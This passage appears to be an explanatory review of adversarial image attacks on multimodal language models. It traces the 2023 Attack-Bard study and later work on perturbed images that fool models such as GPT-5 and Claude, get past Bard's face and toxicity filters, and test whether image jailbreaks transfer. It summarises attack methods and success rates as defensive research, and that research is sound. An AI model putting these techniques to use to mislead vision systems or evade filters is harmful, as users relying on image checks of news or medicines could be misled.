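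The later result is good evidence that an outsider with a dozen open encoders can steer what these models describe, usually towards an object the attacker chooses. It provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o is more or less robust than GPT-4V. The group would have to run the same attack on both models and score the replies the same way to find out.

### Newer models

The newest models in the group's scaling tests are from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents a later benchmark, MultiTrust-X, which keeps MultiTrust's five aspects and counts resistance to adversarial changes as part of robustness.

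The best comparison for attack rates on more recent models comes from a separate paper, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). Its attack matches small crops of the altered image to crops of a target picture. The researchers found that the gradients from different crops were nearly at right angles, so a step that helped with one crop did almost nothing for the next. This resembles the conflict that Liu and colleagues found between surrogates, and part of the remedy, averaging over many crops and carrying momentum from one step to the next, is also similar. The changes raised the success rate from 83% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 8% to 30% on Claude 4.0, and from 98% to 100% on GPT-5.

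The much lower success rate against Claude is consistent with its position in the group's own table at 16/255. As with Bard in 2023, the cause could be a more robust encoder or just one that differs from the surrogates. The near-total success on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that the weakness the group reported in 2023 persisted in later generations of models.

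## 2023 to 2026: how others reported, reused and challenged the work

Journalists reported on the Bard study in autumn 2023, and other researchers later tested its images on newer models. They have sometimes disagreed with the group, and with each other, about what the results mean.

### Press coverage in late 2023

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* came out in November 2023, as governments signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. The article cites a 38% success rate for getting images past Bard's face filter, the highest of four results. Dong and colleagues got that result with small photographs, 250 pixels square, at a budget of 32/255. At the same budget, only 7% of larger photographs, 1,024 pixels square, got through. Across the four tests, each on 100 photographs, 57 of 400 attempts (14%)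 succeeded.

The article also attributes the rates for Bard, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot to 200 images, though the group tested 100. The published Attack-Bard set contains 200, which may explain the error. Despite its headline, the article omits the result for GPT-4V, OpenAI's own model.

The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned GPT-4V but misdescribed one of the attacks. The text description attack only tried to make Bard describe the picture wrongly, but the site reported that it made models answer requests they should have refused. The tests on Bard's face and toxicity filters come closer to that description, but they only got pictures past a filter and did not get a language model to help with a harmful request. The site also presented the whole study as evidence that safety mechanisms are easy to bypass, although the main success rates measure wrong descriptions.

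Neither article carries a response from Google.

### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1 reasoning models are harder to fool when developers let them write out more intermediate steps before answering. Most of the attacks used text, such as instructions planted in a web page, and many of these almost never worked once the model reasoned for long enough.

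For images, the researchers tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, on the Attack-Bard set. They listed the class labels in the prompt and asked the model which one applied. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so the results are not comparable with the 2023 rates, which counted only free descriptions that got the main object wrong. They also tested the model on the unaltered images and on a separate set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel.

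Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more reasoning "consistently improves model robustness" on the Attack-Bard images. But accuracy on the unaltered images rose too, so part of the gain may come from better classification in general rather than resistance to the attack. The image tests were also less demanding than the text tests, because they used special prompting, which the researchers avoided elsewhere, and kept the attack strength fixed. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had adapted the images to o1, and they leave stronger image attacks to future research.

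*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, by a team mostly from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, gives a less encouraging reading of the same results. The team read OpenAI's graph as showing that attack success fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, or 14 fewer mistakes on 200 images. Both readings are fair, because the success rate fell but stayed high. The remaining success rate matters more to anyone who has to rely on the model, and OpenAI's tests with text attacks show that reasoning can reduce it much further.

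Dong said in his 2026 interview with DeepTech深科技 that OpenAI later used the group's attack methods to evaluate o1's robustness. OpenAI actually reused images that the group had built in 2023 on open surrogate models, and did not run the common weakness attack against o1. The old images still fooled the newer model fairly often, and an attacker who built new images to target o1 might do better.

### The Livermore experiments

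The Livermore researchers suspected that reasoning fails on these images because the vision encoder has already lost the information the model needs to reason about. They proposed that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked images more closely resemble the model's training data. If so, adversarial training should make reasoning more useful.

They tested this on the Attack-Bard set with three versions of an open model, LLaVA-v1.5. One had no adversarial training. Another, FARE, had a vision encoder lightly retrained on adversarial images at a budget of 2/255. The third, Delta2, had adversarial training at 8/255 throughout, starting with the encoder's original training on web images and captions. Each version picked a label from 30 options, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Two much larger models without adversarial training chose from 1,000 options. The table gives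 each model's accuracy.

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered, no reasoning | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
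| Qwen 2.5 72B | None | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two hardened models as much on attacked images as on unaltered ones. The other three gained about five points less on attacked images. The researchers report a statistically significant benefit on attacked images only for the hardened models, but they used a strict threshold (p < 0.01). The gains for LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.042) and Qwen (p = 0.013) would be significant at the more usual 0.05. So reasoning probably helps an ordinary model a little, as OpenAI found.

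Hardening made a bigger difference than reasoning did. On attacked images, FARE scored 56% without any reasoning, while LLaVA-v1.5 scored 44.5% with it.

A second experiment shows where the information is lost. The researchers had each LLaVA version describe the attacked images, then gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it for each image's label. For a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, LLaVA-v1.5 described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more. Across all the images, extra reasoning did not help Claude when the descriptions came from LLaVA-v1.5.

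The pattern also held for InternVL 3.5, an open model trained to reason at length. Thousands of words of reasoning substantially improved its accuracy on the attacked images only after the researchers hardened its encoder. When shown an altered picture of a weevil, the hardened model mentioned the insect's long snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

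Attack-Bard is a fairly mild test, because its makers had no access to the models it attacks. The Livermore researchers therefore also ran white-box attacks with a very large perturbation limit of 64/255. As a crude substitute for reasoning, they put the right answer in the prompt and repeated it up to five times. This raised the average number of steps the attack needed from about 6 to about 7 for LLaVA-v1.5, and from about 25 to about 63 for Delta2.

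These results bear on the group's 2023 doubts about adversarial training, which concerned lost accuracy, heavy computation and narrow protection. On unaltered images, the hardened LLaVA models scored about 8 points lower than the original without reasoning and about 10 points lower with it. This loss may be avoidable, since some ways of hardening InternVL kept its accuracy on unaltered images and still made reasoning more useful. Hardening InternVL also took only modest computation, because the researchers retrained just the encoder, on a single machine with four graphics processors. The Attack-Bard tests do not show whether the protection is narrow, since their images obey the same kind of per-pixel limit as the ones used in training. The Livermore researchers suggest adversarial training mainly for security applications and do not recommend it for every model.

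### Why jailbreaks rarely transfer

Dong and colleagues did not test whether altered images could jailbreak closed models, meaning get them to do something they would normally refuse, such as give dangerous instructions. They called wrong descriptions, such as reporting a cat that isn't there, "not very harmful in some sense" and left black-box attacks on the alignment of commercial models to future work.

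In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. They optimised each image to make one or more surrogate models give harmful and useful answers to a range of requests, then tried it on other models. The images always worked on the surrogates but almost never on other models. Attacking eight models together did not help, nor did choosing a target with the same vision encoder or language model as the surrogate.

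Image jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies of a model. When the target differed from the surrogate only in some additional training data, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate. The July 2024 version of *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports that using an ensemble of eight such near-copies worked better still, bringing most targets close to the maximum. An outsider attacking a commercial model has no near-copies of it. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible, only that they mostly failed to find any.

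One target resisted even the ensemble of eight. It started from the same components as the others, but its makers had trained the connecting layer alone before training it together with the language model. The researchers infer that how image information enters the language model matters a great deal for a jailbreak.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, turn this into a general explanation. Imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently inside:

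first network: f(x) = w · φ(x)

second network: f(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

φ(x) is the first network's internal representation of the input x, and w is the set of weights that turns it into an output. The matrix Q rearranges the representation, and the second network's weights undo the rearrangement. If an attacker changes x, both networks go wrong in the same way, because they compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the internal representation, the first output shifts by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if the two representations happen to line up. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the second shift is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way, and its average size is about √(2/πH) of the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is just over 1%.

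Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input to a multimodal model's language part, while an image acts more like a change to its internal representation. If so, an image jailbreak would depend on the internal arrangement of one particular model. In their experiments, text jailbreaks transferred between multimodal models, in some cases every time, while image jailbreaks transferred only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

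Getting a model to describe an image wrongly requires much less. The attacker changes pixels, which are the vision encoder's ordinary input, and the language model only has to describe what the resulting embedding resembles, which breaks no rule. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the proof covers only an idealised pair of networks. It does fit the Bard results, where attacking the vision encoders worked better than trying to make the model produce a particular sentence.

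It may also explain why, as Dong recalls in an interview with DeepTech深科技, researchers at Berkeley emailed to ask how the group had fooled the commercial models. They had not managed anything similar themselves. Dong does not name them, but others had run into difficulty. *Image Hijacks* (2023) describes images that force a model to produce outputs of the attacker's choice, but these images did not transfer beyond the two models they were made to attack.

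### How later papers cite the study

Several papers somewhat overstate the Bard study's findings or misreport them. A table in the July 2024 version of *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* lists the Bard study's results as "Misclassify" and "Jailbreak", and marks the attack as transferable. "Jailbreak" presumably refers to the images that got past Bard's filters, but a reader could easily think the Bard study had found the kind of transferable jailbreak that the later paper reports failing to find.

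*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) correctly cites the 22% success rate. It concludes that closed models remain vulnerable through their visual components despite strong text-based safety filters. The point about visual components is a fair summary, but the filters that the group tested on Bard screened images, not text.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also cites the study, as does newer work on both attack and defence. For example, *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) cites it and proposes a purification method for multimodal models, the type of defence the group had favoured.

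### Tests on models from 2026

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the newest models for which results have been published. To show the least that an attacker could achieve, they deliberately used a basic attack that other researchers had proposed in 2016, and ran it on open encoders. In most tests the perturbation budget was 8/255, half that of the Bard study.

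In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked each model five times whether the picture was authentic. In another, they made 90 altered photographs of ten public figures and asked the models who was shown.

| Model | Called a real event fake | Did not recognise the person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 84% | 22% |
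| Grok 4.2 | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 | 68% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 88% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |

The Gemini row combines two models, an image-generating version of Gemini 3 Pro in the first test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second. The first test is small, and its 40 answers cover only eight photographs, so they provide less information than answers about 40 different photographs would. The researchers write that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen was fooled slightly less than half the time. The tables lack rates for unaltered photographs, so some of the failures to recognise a person may have nothing to do with the attack. Ordinary error is a much less likely explanation when a model names the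 specific person the attacker chose.

Refusals protected some products, as with Bing Chat in 2023. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 withstood the identity test, but both failed when the researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. At a budget of 32/255, both described it as safe to take during pregnancy in all five attempts, as did Grok, Qwen and Llama. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning.

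These models could give harmful answers without breaking any rules. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests is no defence here, because the model misreads the image and answers accordingly. Misdescription is therefore a more serious safety problem than it was in 2023, when the typical result was Bard mistaking a panda for a woman's face. People now ask chatbots to check news photographs and medicines, and can be harmed by believing a wrong reply.
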